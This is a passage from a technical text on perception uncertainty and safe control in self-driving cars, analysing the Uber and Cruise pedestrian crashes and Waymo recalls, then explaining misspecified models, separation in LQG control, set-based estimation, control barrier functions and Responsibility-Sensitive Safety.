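When avoiding a collision required braking beyond either of these limits, the software held off braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression." During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the second began.

Uber told NTSB that it had introduced the wait because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since other vehicles had already run into the back of its self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms. Waiting also filters out brief errors effectively. If false obstacles have a 70% chance of lasting through each tenth of a second, only about 3% of them last a full second. But a car travelling at 44 mph covers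 almost 20 m in that second, even if the obstacle is real.

In Tempe, the sensors had been detecting something in the road for 4.4 seconds before the wait began. If the system had kept the same track each time it reclassified the object, that track would have provided much of the confirmation that the wait was meant to obtain.

The effect of the wait is hard to separate from that of another rule. If braking within the limits could not prevent a crash, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. This rule would have prevented hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact even without the wait. The wait delayed the alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

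The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the wait began. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at that point, with no wait and no limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would have been about 17 mph instead of 39 mph. Removing only the wait would have reduced it to about 35 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have done better, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 versions, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

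### Causes and changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond.

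The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 and rarely reviewed videos of them at work. The NTSB cited the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

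On this account, the software's flaws were a risk that Uber should have managed. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained operators for this, but its software did not assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the changes Uber had made by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its class changes. Uber also ended action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s³. With that limit, the latest moment to brake in Tempe would have been 1.6 seconds before impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds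 before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The software included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped. Uber said that false alarms had not increased since it ended action suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Class uncertainty in current trackers

The estimated class of a tracked object changes fairly often. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most likely class changed for 2.1% of tracked objects in a large dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of these cases. Giving the prediction software the full class probabilities improved its forecasts when the classification was wrong. This helps only if the probabilities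 reflect real uncertainty, but in the Lyft data they were nearly always close to 0 or 1, even for objects whose class changed.

According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), prediction software still typically uses only the most likely class. The alternatives the survey reviews include keeping several track hypotheses, predicting directly from detections without forming tracks, and using an occupancy grid, which records which parts of space are filled. A grid can represent a person pushing a bicycle without classifying them, but it needs extra processing to tell objects apart and determine how each is moving.

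Osterburg and colleagues kept the classes but gave each its own noise covariances. On a standard set of driving recordings, their tracks switched to a different object 190 times, compared with 235 for Poly-MOT, a leading tracker. They tuned and tested their method on the same recordings, so the improvement may be smaller on other data.

They also found that the trackers were severely overconfident. The normalised estimation error squared should have averaged about 9, but it averaged 20 for their tracker and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for Poly-MOT, probably because Poly-MOT assigned almost no variance to at least one quantity. When they also tuned the measurement noise to raise the tracking score further, the score rose slightly but the average error statistic jumped to 2,092. The score measures how well a tracker finds and follows the right objects, so a tracker can score well while giving a braking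 system far too small a margin.

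## Events that the system's model leaves out

Uber's software had a class for pedestrians, although it never assigned that class to the woman in Tempe. Sometimes the right answer isn't among a system's hypotheses. If the system's estimator uses Bayes' rule, its output can't show this, because the rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses that the designers listed. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses describes the process that produces the measurements.

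### The nearest wrong hypothesis

Suppose a tracker has only two classes, vehicle and pedestrian, and starts by giving each a probability of 50%. In every frame, a detector reports whether the object's outline is wide or narrow. Vehicles look wide in 90% of frames and pedestrians in 10%. The object ahead is a loose horse, which keeps turning and looks wide in 60% of frames. After 20 frames, 12 of them wide, the tracker multiplies each class's starting probability by the probability of that sequence, treating the frames as independent:

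vehicle: 0.5 × 0.9¹² × 0.1⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹

pedestrian: 0.5 × 0.1¹² × 0.9⁸ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹³

The system then scales the two numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives a probability of 99.98% that the horse is a vehicle. Both classes fit the data badly. A real vehicle would look narrow in eight or more of 20 frames only about once in 2,400 attempts. The scaling removes that information because it keeps only the ratio between the two classes.

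More frames make the tracker more confident in the wrong answer. Its belief converges on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average of ln(p/q), where p is the true probability of each measurement and q is its probability under the hypothesis. For the horse, the divergence is 0.31 for "vehicle" and 0.75 for "pedestrian", so each new frame adds an average of 0.44 to the log odds of "vehicle" over "pedestrian". Neural networks that classify images usually have the same limitation, because their final step turns the scores for the listed classes into numbers that add up to 1.

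Designers can add a class for unknown objects, as Gansch and Adee do, but they then have to specify what unknown objects look like. Suppose they give this class a starting probability of 1% and assume that unknown objects look wide half the time. After the same 20 frames, the probability of "unknown" is 87%. If the horse stands sideways and looks wide in 17 frames instead, the probability of "unknown" is about 0.01%, because the horse looks much like a vehicle. Even when "unknown" is the most probable class, the tracker has no model of how a horse moves.

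### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

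At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the robotaxi, which had no passengers or safety driver, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The robotaxi had been tracking her for 30 seconds. Its software predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, so it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still crossing the lane. Koopman points out that California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down.

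The software correctly predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The paths that the software predicted for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision. It had good estimates of both road users but did not consider that one might hit the other.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras. Less than a second later, the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her, and from then on it detected and classified her only intermittently. Koopman doesn't give a reason. The tracker could have used a motion model based on walking, which may have led it to reject detections of someone a car was carrying along. At her last walking speed, she would have moved 12 cm in a tenth of a second, while the Nissan covered 97 cm.

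The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 m) ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided her. The stopping distance supports this, since brakes as strong as those of the Volvo in Tempe would stop a car from 18.4 mph in about 3.8 m, leaving a third of a second for the brakes to respond. The software sent its braking command half a second after she entered the lane, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Cruise still wrote in its summary of the findings that the car "unavoidably struck her".

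The software braked because it detected something in the space ahead, though it had not recognised a person. Like an occupancy grid, this kind of detector works without classifying objects, but here it responded too late to prevent the collision.

### The wrong kind of collision

The robotaxi's front bumper hit the woman, its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its collision detection software classified the impact as a side collision. The software located impacts using object tracks from just before they occurred, and at that point the woman was so close to the car that its body largely hid her from the lidar.

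According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. A map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

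A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body held the car back and made its left front wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a halt 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without that response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software had again classified the event as the closest match among those it could represent, this time a problem with the car's own motion, and the response to that problem happened to be correct.

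Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, but Cruise recalled all 950 copies of the driving software and reported that all of them had the defect. Both can be true because every copy worked as designed and the design did not cover this situation. Cruise describes the situation as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". That description may be too narrow, because Koopman concludes from the reports that the pedestrian was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood before it ran over her.

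Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would have one such collision every 15 weeks to three years. Cruise based the estimate on past driving data and simulations of comparable circumstances, so the estimate does not cover other events that the software's model leaves out.

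Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and used the phrase "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but the car could have driven more safely without foreseeing it. Koopman argues that a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane, a collision beside the car and sudden braking by the Nissan were each a sign of danger. Slowing down would have been a sensible response to any of them.

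### Fallback manoeuvres need an estimate too

Robotaxi companies often rely on a fallback that brings the car to a "minimal risk condition" when something goes wrong. The term comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk need not be minimal.

The fallback of pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car but disastrous if a person is trapped underneath. Suppose that staying in the lane causes one unit of harm on average, while pulling over causes none if nobody is under the car and 1,000 units if somebody is. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 0.1%. Software that doesn't represent this possibility in effect sets its probability to zero, so it would pull over however much harm the designers assign to dragging someone.

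The robotaxi's sensor data was enough to keep the probability well above 0.1%. Its tracking system had lost a person within a few metres of the car, and a moment later the car hit something. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until the position of every vulnerable road user was clear, including anyone who might be under it. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started to pull over.

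Waiting also has drawbacks. Stranded Cruise cars had previously blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have encouraged the company to make its cars move out of the way quickly. A stopped car can also be in serious danger, for example on a level crossing or in a fast freeway lane, so designers cannot treat stopping as the safe response to every unknown situation.

### Waymo's freeway and police-signal recalls

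Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, but several of its recalls concern situations that its software handled badly. In the US, a recall is often a software update. The manufacturer must file a report describing the defect, but the report doesn't always show which part of the software failed.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributes the behaviour to giving other freeway hazards the wrong priority, which would be a planning failure, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which would be a perception failure. The report's field for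 the cause is blank, and the remedy changed both recognition and priorities, so it does not show which failure occurred.

Waymo is more specific about Phoenix, saying that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. This suggests a perception failure, though the cars may have detected the signs without working out that they applied to the road ahead.

The remedy also slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. This is a good use of an uncertain belief, because the car can slow down without being sure it is in one. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo cars were involved in eleven more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another case, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove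 onto the shoulder.

California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a permanent remedy. Waymo explained that cars may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances, which does not show whether the failure was in perception, prediction or planning.

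The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the person who gave it, so the software has to retain it. The software may have dropped the instruction when the officer was out of view, predicted that the instruction had ended, or retained it and planned badly. Waymo's explanation is consistent with all three. The company had completed a software update for this problem on 6 November.

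### The school-bus fix

Waymo identified a cause much more clearly in an earlier recall. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. One was a long-standing feature that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The other was a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do, introduced in a release dated 20 August. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

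On this account, prediction and planning failed while the sensors worked normally. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It completed the update on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district then told NHTSA, the road safety regulator, about five more incidents that month.

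In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix had been adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post about the filing, quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

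Most incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because the period after it was much longer. The update was completed eight weeks after the first known incident and almost a year before the query. If there had been 10 incidents before the update and 15 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. NHTSA has kept the actual total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the change. The later incidents show that the update did not end the problem, although they may have different causes from the one Waymo corrected.

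### Restricting where the car drives

Engineers can leave difficult situations out of a guarantee by limiting where and when the system operates. The permitted conditions, called the operational design domain, may specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. In California, regulators have to approve this domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state's motor vehicle department approved an expanded domain in November 2025.

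Excluding freeways is an effective restriction because a car can check its route against a map before setting off. Other limits are harder to enforce. Waymo disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy. Those measures keep cars away from places where floods are likely, but if a road floods unexpectedly, the car has to recognise with its own sensors that it has left its domain.

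An operating domain also describes conditions much better than events. The Cruise crash happened on a city street with a 25 mph limit, and the investigators did not name weather or lighting as a cause. No practical limit on roads or weather would have ruled out another car throwing a pedestrian into the lane.

### Hazards without faults

Koopman connects Exponent's finding of no fault with ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard titled "Safety of the intended functionality". Older safety methods for cars deal mainly with broken components and software that departs from its specification. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as specified but the specification, or the performance of a sensor or algorithm, is inadequate for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse.

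Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that could trigger such a hazard, then change the design or restrict the system's use, test the result and keep monitoring the system on the road. They classify scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They can test known hazardous scenarios right away, but must first discover unknown ones through road testing, varied simulations or accidents.

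The Good–Turing method gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of events recorded. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and 200 kinds have appeared only once, the chance is about 2%. The method assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones, so a new city or a software update can invalidate the estimate. In the case of Waymo's school-bus recall, the feature for priority vehicles caused the behaviour only after the company changed the predictions. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

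### Recognising the unfamiliar

Software can also check whether its current measurements resemble anything in its model or training data. In the horse example, the tracker could have raised an alarm because 12 wide frames out of 20 were very improbable under both classes. This check works like a consistency test for a filter, and it uses the information that Bayes' rule discards when it scales the probabilities.

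Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off as setting the buoy's alarm. At ten frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one ordinary frame in 1,000 produces 36 false alarms an hour. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar objects, starting with those that look most like something familiar, such as the horse standing sideways.

In the San Francisco collision, a pedestrian, a Nissan and a crosswalk would all have looked familiar in a single image. Their movement from one image to the next was unusual, so a detector for unusual events would have had to check the sequence. It might have had a better chance once the pedestrian's legs were sticking out from under the car. Even a correct alarm would show only that the car's belief about its surroundings was unreliable, and the car would still have to decide what to do.

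### Asking a person

Remote assistance lets a car in an unclear situation get information or advice from a person elsewhere. That person can supply a hypothesis that the software lacks, if the software requests help and waits for it. The Cruise robotaxi did not wait, although the staff who connected to it could tell from the video that it had hit a pedestrian.

A remote human assistant can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo completed its school-bus update. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a question to remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the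 bus while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

An answer from remote assistance is a measurement, and the car's software can weigh it like any other. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 32%, which is far too high to drive past children. The car could wait and ask a second agent, though two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

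## Choosing safe actions under a worst-case error bound

An agent has to act even though sensors, trackers and remote assistants all leave some error in its estimate of its surroundings. The simplest policy is to treat the estimate as the true state. For one important class of systems, this policy performs best on average, but it doesn't guarantee safety and can fail badly if the system model is slightly wrong.

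### Designing the estimator and controller separately

Suppose the drifting buoy has a thruster and its owner wants the buoy to stay at a fixed point. The penalty each second is the square of the buoy's distance from that point plus the square of the distance the thruster moves it. If the thruster's controller had the buoy's exact offset x, the best rule would be to move the buoy by −0.62x, which removes 62% of the offset every second. If the controller has only the Kalman filter's estimate x̂, the best rule is the same with x̂ in place of x, so it moves the buoy by −0.62x̂.

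This is an example of the separation principle, which applies to problems with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (LQG problems). Engineers can design the controller as if it knew the state, design the filter without considering the controller, and then connect the two. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves that no other policy based on the same measurements has a lower expected cost.

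The principle holds because the filter accounts for the thruster's known movements, so those movements do not affect the size of the estimation error. With exact knowledge, the buoy's average cost would be 1.62 per second. The estimation error adds 1.00, which no control rule can reduce. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, warn that early proofs often took this independence for granted. In continuous time, proving that a nonlinear controller cannot extract extra information from the measurements takes careful work.

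Separation fails when actions change what the sensors can measure. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies sensors whose reading is (C₀ + C₁u)x plus noise, where x is the state and u is the action. If the action makes C₀ + C₁u zero, the reading is pure noise. In the paper's two-step example, the standard controller's first action does this. When the sensor is otherwise accurate enough, that action is a local maximum of the cost, so any small change to it would lower the cost.

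### A small modelling error can cause instability

In 1978, the control theorist John Doyle examined the stability margins of LQG controllers, meaning how far a real system can differ from its model before the controller makes it unstable. A controller that receives the true state stays stable even if the actuator is half as strong as the model assumes, or many times stronger. Doyle's counterexample shows that no such margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on a Kalman filter to estimate the state.

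The system in the counterexample has two state variables, and the sensor measures only the first:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Suppose the real actuator applies m times the intended input u, while the filter uses the model's value of m = 1. If d is the filter's gain and f is the controller's, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both gains are always above 4 in this example, so an actuator 6.25% stronger than the model assumes is enough to make the system unstable. If both gains are 12, an actuator 0.7% stronger is enough. The gains rise when the designer expects larger disturbances or cares less about control effort, and the margin can become arbitrarily small. If the same controller used the true state instead of an estimate, with f = 12, the system would be stable with any actuator that has more than a sixth of the assumed strength.

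The filter causes the fragility because it uses the model to predict the effect of each action. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, each action produces a prediction error. This error changes the estimate and therefore the next action, creating a feedback loop that high gains amplify.

Doyle's result means that an LQG controller may be fragile, so engineers have to check each one. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) apply LQG control to LIGO, whose detectors each have more than 300 controllers that add noise to the measurements. They use LQG to calculate the lowest noise that any controller could achieve. The optimal solutions tend to lie at the edge of stability, so MacMillan and McCuller add a robustness requirement, which reduces performance somewhat.

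Learning a controller from data doesn't avoid the problem. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on how much worse than optimal a linear controller will perform when any algorithm learns it from a fixed set of recordings. Fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's, can need especially large amounts of data. For some systems, no controller is robust, so designers have to change the machine or its sensors.

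### Sets that contain the true state

The separation principle concerns average performance, which can be good even if a policy occasionally causes a disaster. A worst-case guarantee needs an estimate that rules some states out completely. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe (1968) assumed only that disturbances and sensor errors stay within certain limits, and calculated a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. This set contains every state that fits both the measurements and the limits, so it contains the true state as long as the limits hold. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) developed the method further and credited the approach to Witsenhausen.

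Suppose the buoy, without its thruster, moves at most 1 m each second and its sensor is never wrong by more than 2 m. A reading of 10 m places the buoy between 8 and 12 m. One second later it could be anywhere from 7 to 13 m. If the sensor then reads 12.5 m, the buoy must also be between 10.5 and 14.5 m, which leaves 10.5 to 13 m, an error set 2.5 m wide. If the sensor had read 10 m again, the set would still be 4 m wide. The size of the set therefore depends on the readings, unlike the error covariance of a Kalman filter.

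A reading of 16 m would leave the set of possible positions empty, which would prove that at least one of the limits is wrong. The limits can also be wrong when the set isn't empty. If the sensor has a constant bias of 5 m, for example, the set will never contain the buoy, even though it will never be empty.

Between measurements the set grows. Suppose a car knows a pedestrian's position to within 0.2 m and their speed to within 0.3 m/s, and the pedestrian can change pace by at most 1 m/s each second. After t seconds without a measurement, the predicted position could be wrong by

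0.2 + 0.3t + 0.5t² metres

This is 1 m after one second and 2.8 m after two. Worst-case sets grow faster than typical errors because they include the case where every disturbance pushes in the same direction. After 25 seconds without a reading, the set for the buoy extends 25 m further each way. If the buoy instead moved randomly, with a standard deviation of 1 m each second, its movement over those 25 seconds would have a standard deviation of only 5 m.

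The agent then needs an action that is safe for every state in the set. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 m to stop, updates its estimate ten times a second, and has an error set that places a pedestrian 10.5 to 13 m ahead. The car has to brake now, because by the next update the pedestrian could be only 9.5 m away. In the wrong-way driver example, no action is safe for every state.

Calculating the exact set is usually impossible for nonlinear systems, so algorithms enclose it in a simpler shape, such as a box or an ellipsoid. Holzinger and Althoff (2026) tested 14 methods in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*. All 14 completed 100 steps on a mildly nonlinear oscillator with two state variables. Four failed when the oscillator was strongly nonlinear, including the ellipsoid method that had produced the smallest sets on the mildly nonlinear version.

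The hardest test was a chain of 30 water tanks, with sensors in 21 of them. Only three methods completed all 100 steps. Several failed because their sets grew to include impossible water levels, for which the equations no longer worked. Of the eight methods that reached 40 steps, three were too slow to run in real time, needing more than half a second to compute each half-second step.

The limits are hard to justify. Gaussian noise has no maximum. If an engineer sets the limit at three standard deviations, the noise in a sensor that takes ten independent readings a second will exceed it about every 37 seconds. The set then contains the true state only with a stated probability.

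### Control barrier functions

An action that is safe now may still leave the agent with no safe action a moment later. A control barrier function prevents this by limiting how quickly the agent may approach danger. It is a function φ of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The agent may take only actions that satisfy

dφ/dt ≥ −γφ

where γ is a positive constant. The closer φ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative if it starts positive.

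For a delivery robot approaching a wall, φ can be the distance to the wall, so φ's rate of change is minus the robot's speed. With γ = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. Engineers often use this inequality to filter an ordinary controller's actions. If a proposed action violates the inequality, the software replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality.

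The inequality uses the true distance. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, adapted it for an estimate that is wrong by at most ε. Let r(x) be the rate at which φ would change without any action, and let g(x) be the effect of each unit of action u. The ordinary condition is then r(x) + g(x)u ≥ −γφ(x). Their version is

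r(x̂) + g(x̂)u − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃|u|) ≥ −γφ(x̂)

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the most that r, γφ and g can change per unit of error in the state. The term with ε is therefore at least as large as the total error that using x̂ instead of x can cause. If the inequality with this term holds for the estimate, the ordinary inequality holds for the true state.

In the robot's case, only L₂ is above zero, and the condition becomes

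speed ≤ 0.5 × (estimated distance − ε)

An error bound of 0.4 m restricts the robot more as it gets closer to the wall. Its top speed falls by 10%, from 2 to 1.8 m/s, when it estimates that the wall is 4 m away, and by 40%, from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s, at an estimated 1 m. It has to stop at an estimated 0.4 m.

The term L₃|u| matters when the effect of an action depends on the uncertain state. Suppose one unit of motor force should raise φ by 1 per second, but the state error makes this uncertain by 0.2. Then each unit is guaranteed to raise φ by only 0.8 per second. If the uncertainty reaches 1, pushing harder guarantees no increase, and the system is safe only if it would be safe without any action. A large enough error can therefore leave no action that satisfies the inequality.

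Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt angle, the ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe set, but the robust version kept it inside. They got the same result when they estimated the Segway's position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples. In that test, the largest error during the robust version's run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover the run.

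The theorem also requires each measurement to determine the state, so it doesn't apply when part of the state is hidden. The paper also describes a common practical shortcut in which engineers let the software violate the inequality at a high penalty. This ensures that the software always finds an action, but the action may not be safe.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, a later paper, addresses the lack of a safe action more directly by starting from a prepared fallback, such as braking to a stop. The software predicts the path the fallback would take from the current estimate, surrounds it with an envelope for the estimation error, and allows other actions only while the whole envelope stays safe. Because the fallback respects the limits of the brakes, a permissible action always exists. The method worked in numerical simulations, but its model includes only bounded sensor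 noise and no disturbances, so it would not cover a pedestrian who unexpectedly changes pace.

### People just out of view

A person hidden behind a van produces no measurements, so the error set has to include every place where someone could be standing unseen. For a car approaching a bend or the brow of a hill, the worst case is a person standing in the lane just beyond the visible stretch. If the car can see a distance D, reacts after a delay T and brakes at a rate a, its speed s must satisfy

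sT + s²/(2a) ≤ D

A car that can see 30 m ahead, starts braking after a 0.5-second delay and slows at 7 m/s² has a highest safe speed of about 17.3 m/s (62 km/h). If the car may overestimate the visible distance by 3 m, it can rely on only 27 m, and its highest safe speed falls to about 16.3 m/s. The same error matters more when the visible distance is short. At 10 m, it lowers the limit from 8.8 to 7 m/s.

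Delay can reduce the maximum safe speed more than position error does. With 30 m of sight and no position error, increasing the delay to 1.5 seconds lowers that speed to 12.5 m/s. With the original delay, a wet road that reduces braking to 5 m/s² lowers it to 15 m/s.

Earlier measurements can limit where someone could be in a hidden region. If the car saw that the space behind a van was empty two seconds ago, and nobody there moves faster than 3 m/s, anyone who has entered since is within 6 m of where they came in. The unseen part of the error set grows inward from the edges of that space, just as the buoy's set grows between readings.

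The calculation assumes that the hidden person stands still. On a one-lane road, the hidden road user might instead be a car approaching at 10 m/s. If its driver has the same delay and brakes equally hard, that car needs about 12 m to stop, which leaves 18 m for the automated car and lowers its limit to 12.7 m/s. If the other driver doesn't brake at all, no speed is safe, because the oncoming car can hit the automated car even when it is stationary. A useful guarantee about traffic therefore has to assume something about other drivers.

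### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed a set of such assumptions. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and wanted a minimum standard that every self-driving car must meet and that others can verify. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns duties such as keeping a safe distance into mathematical rules. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car followed these rules.

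The rule for following another car shows how this works. The worst case it considers is that the car in front suddenly brakes at its maximum rate c. During its response time T, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, after which it brakes at a rate of at least b. If their initial speeds are s₁ at the rear and s₂ in front, the rear car needs a gap of at least

s₁T + aT²/2 + (s₁ + aT)²/(2b) − s₂²/(2c)

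The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the required gap is about 29 m.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the rules for driving behind another car prevent collisions in the model. The method also extends the proof to working code and checks whether a simulation behaves as the model assumes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as breaking safety into concrete conditions that engineers can check. This is an advantage over a promise to drive safely, but the proof assumes the gap and speeds are known, while a car has to estimate them.

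An error in speed can matter more than one in distance. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the rear car's software estimates that it is travelling at 20 m/s, the required gap is almost 5 m longer than the software calculates. To avoid this, the software should calculate the gap using the least favourable values in the error set. If the gap could be 1 m shorter than estimated and the front car 1 m/s slower, the rear car should keep an estimated gap of about 33 m instead of 29 m.

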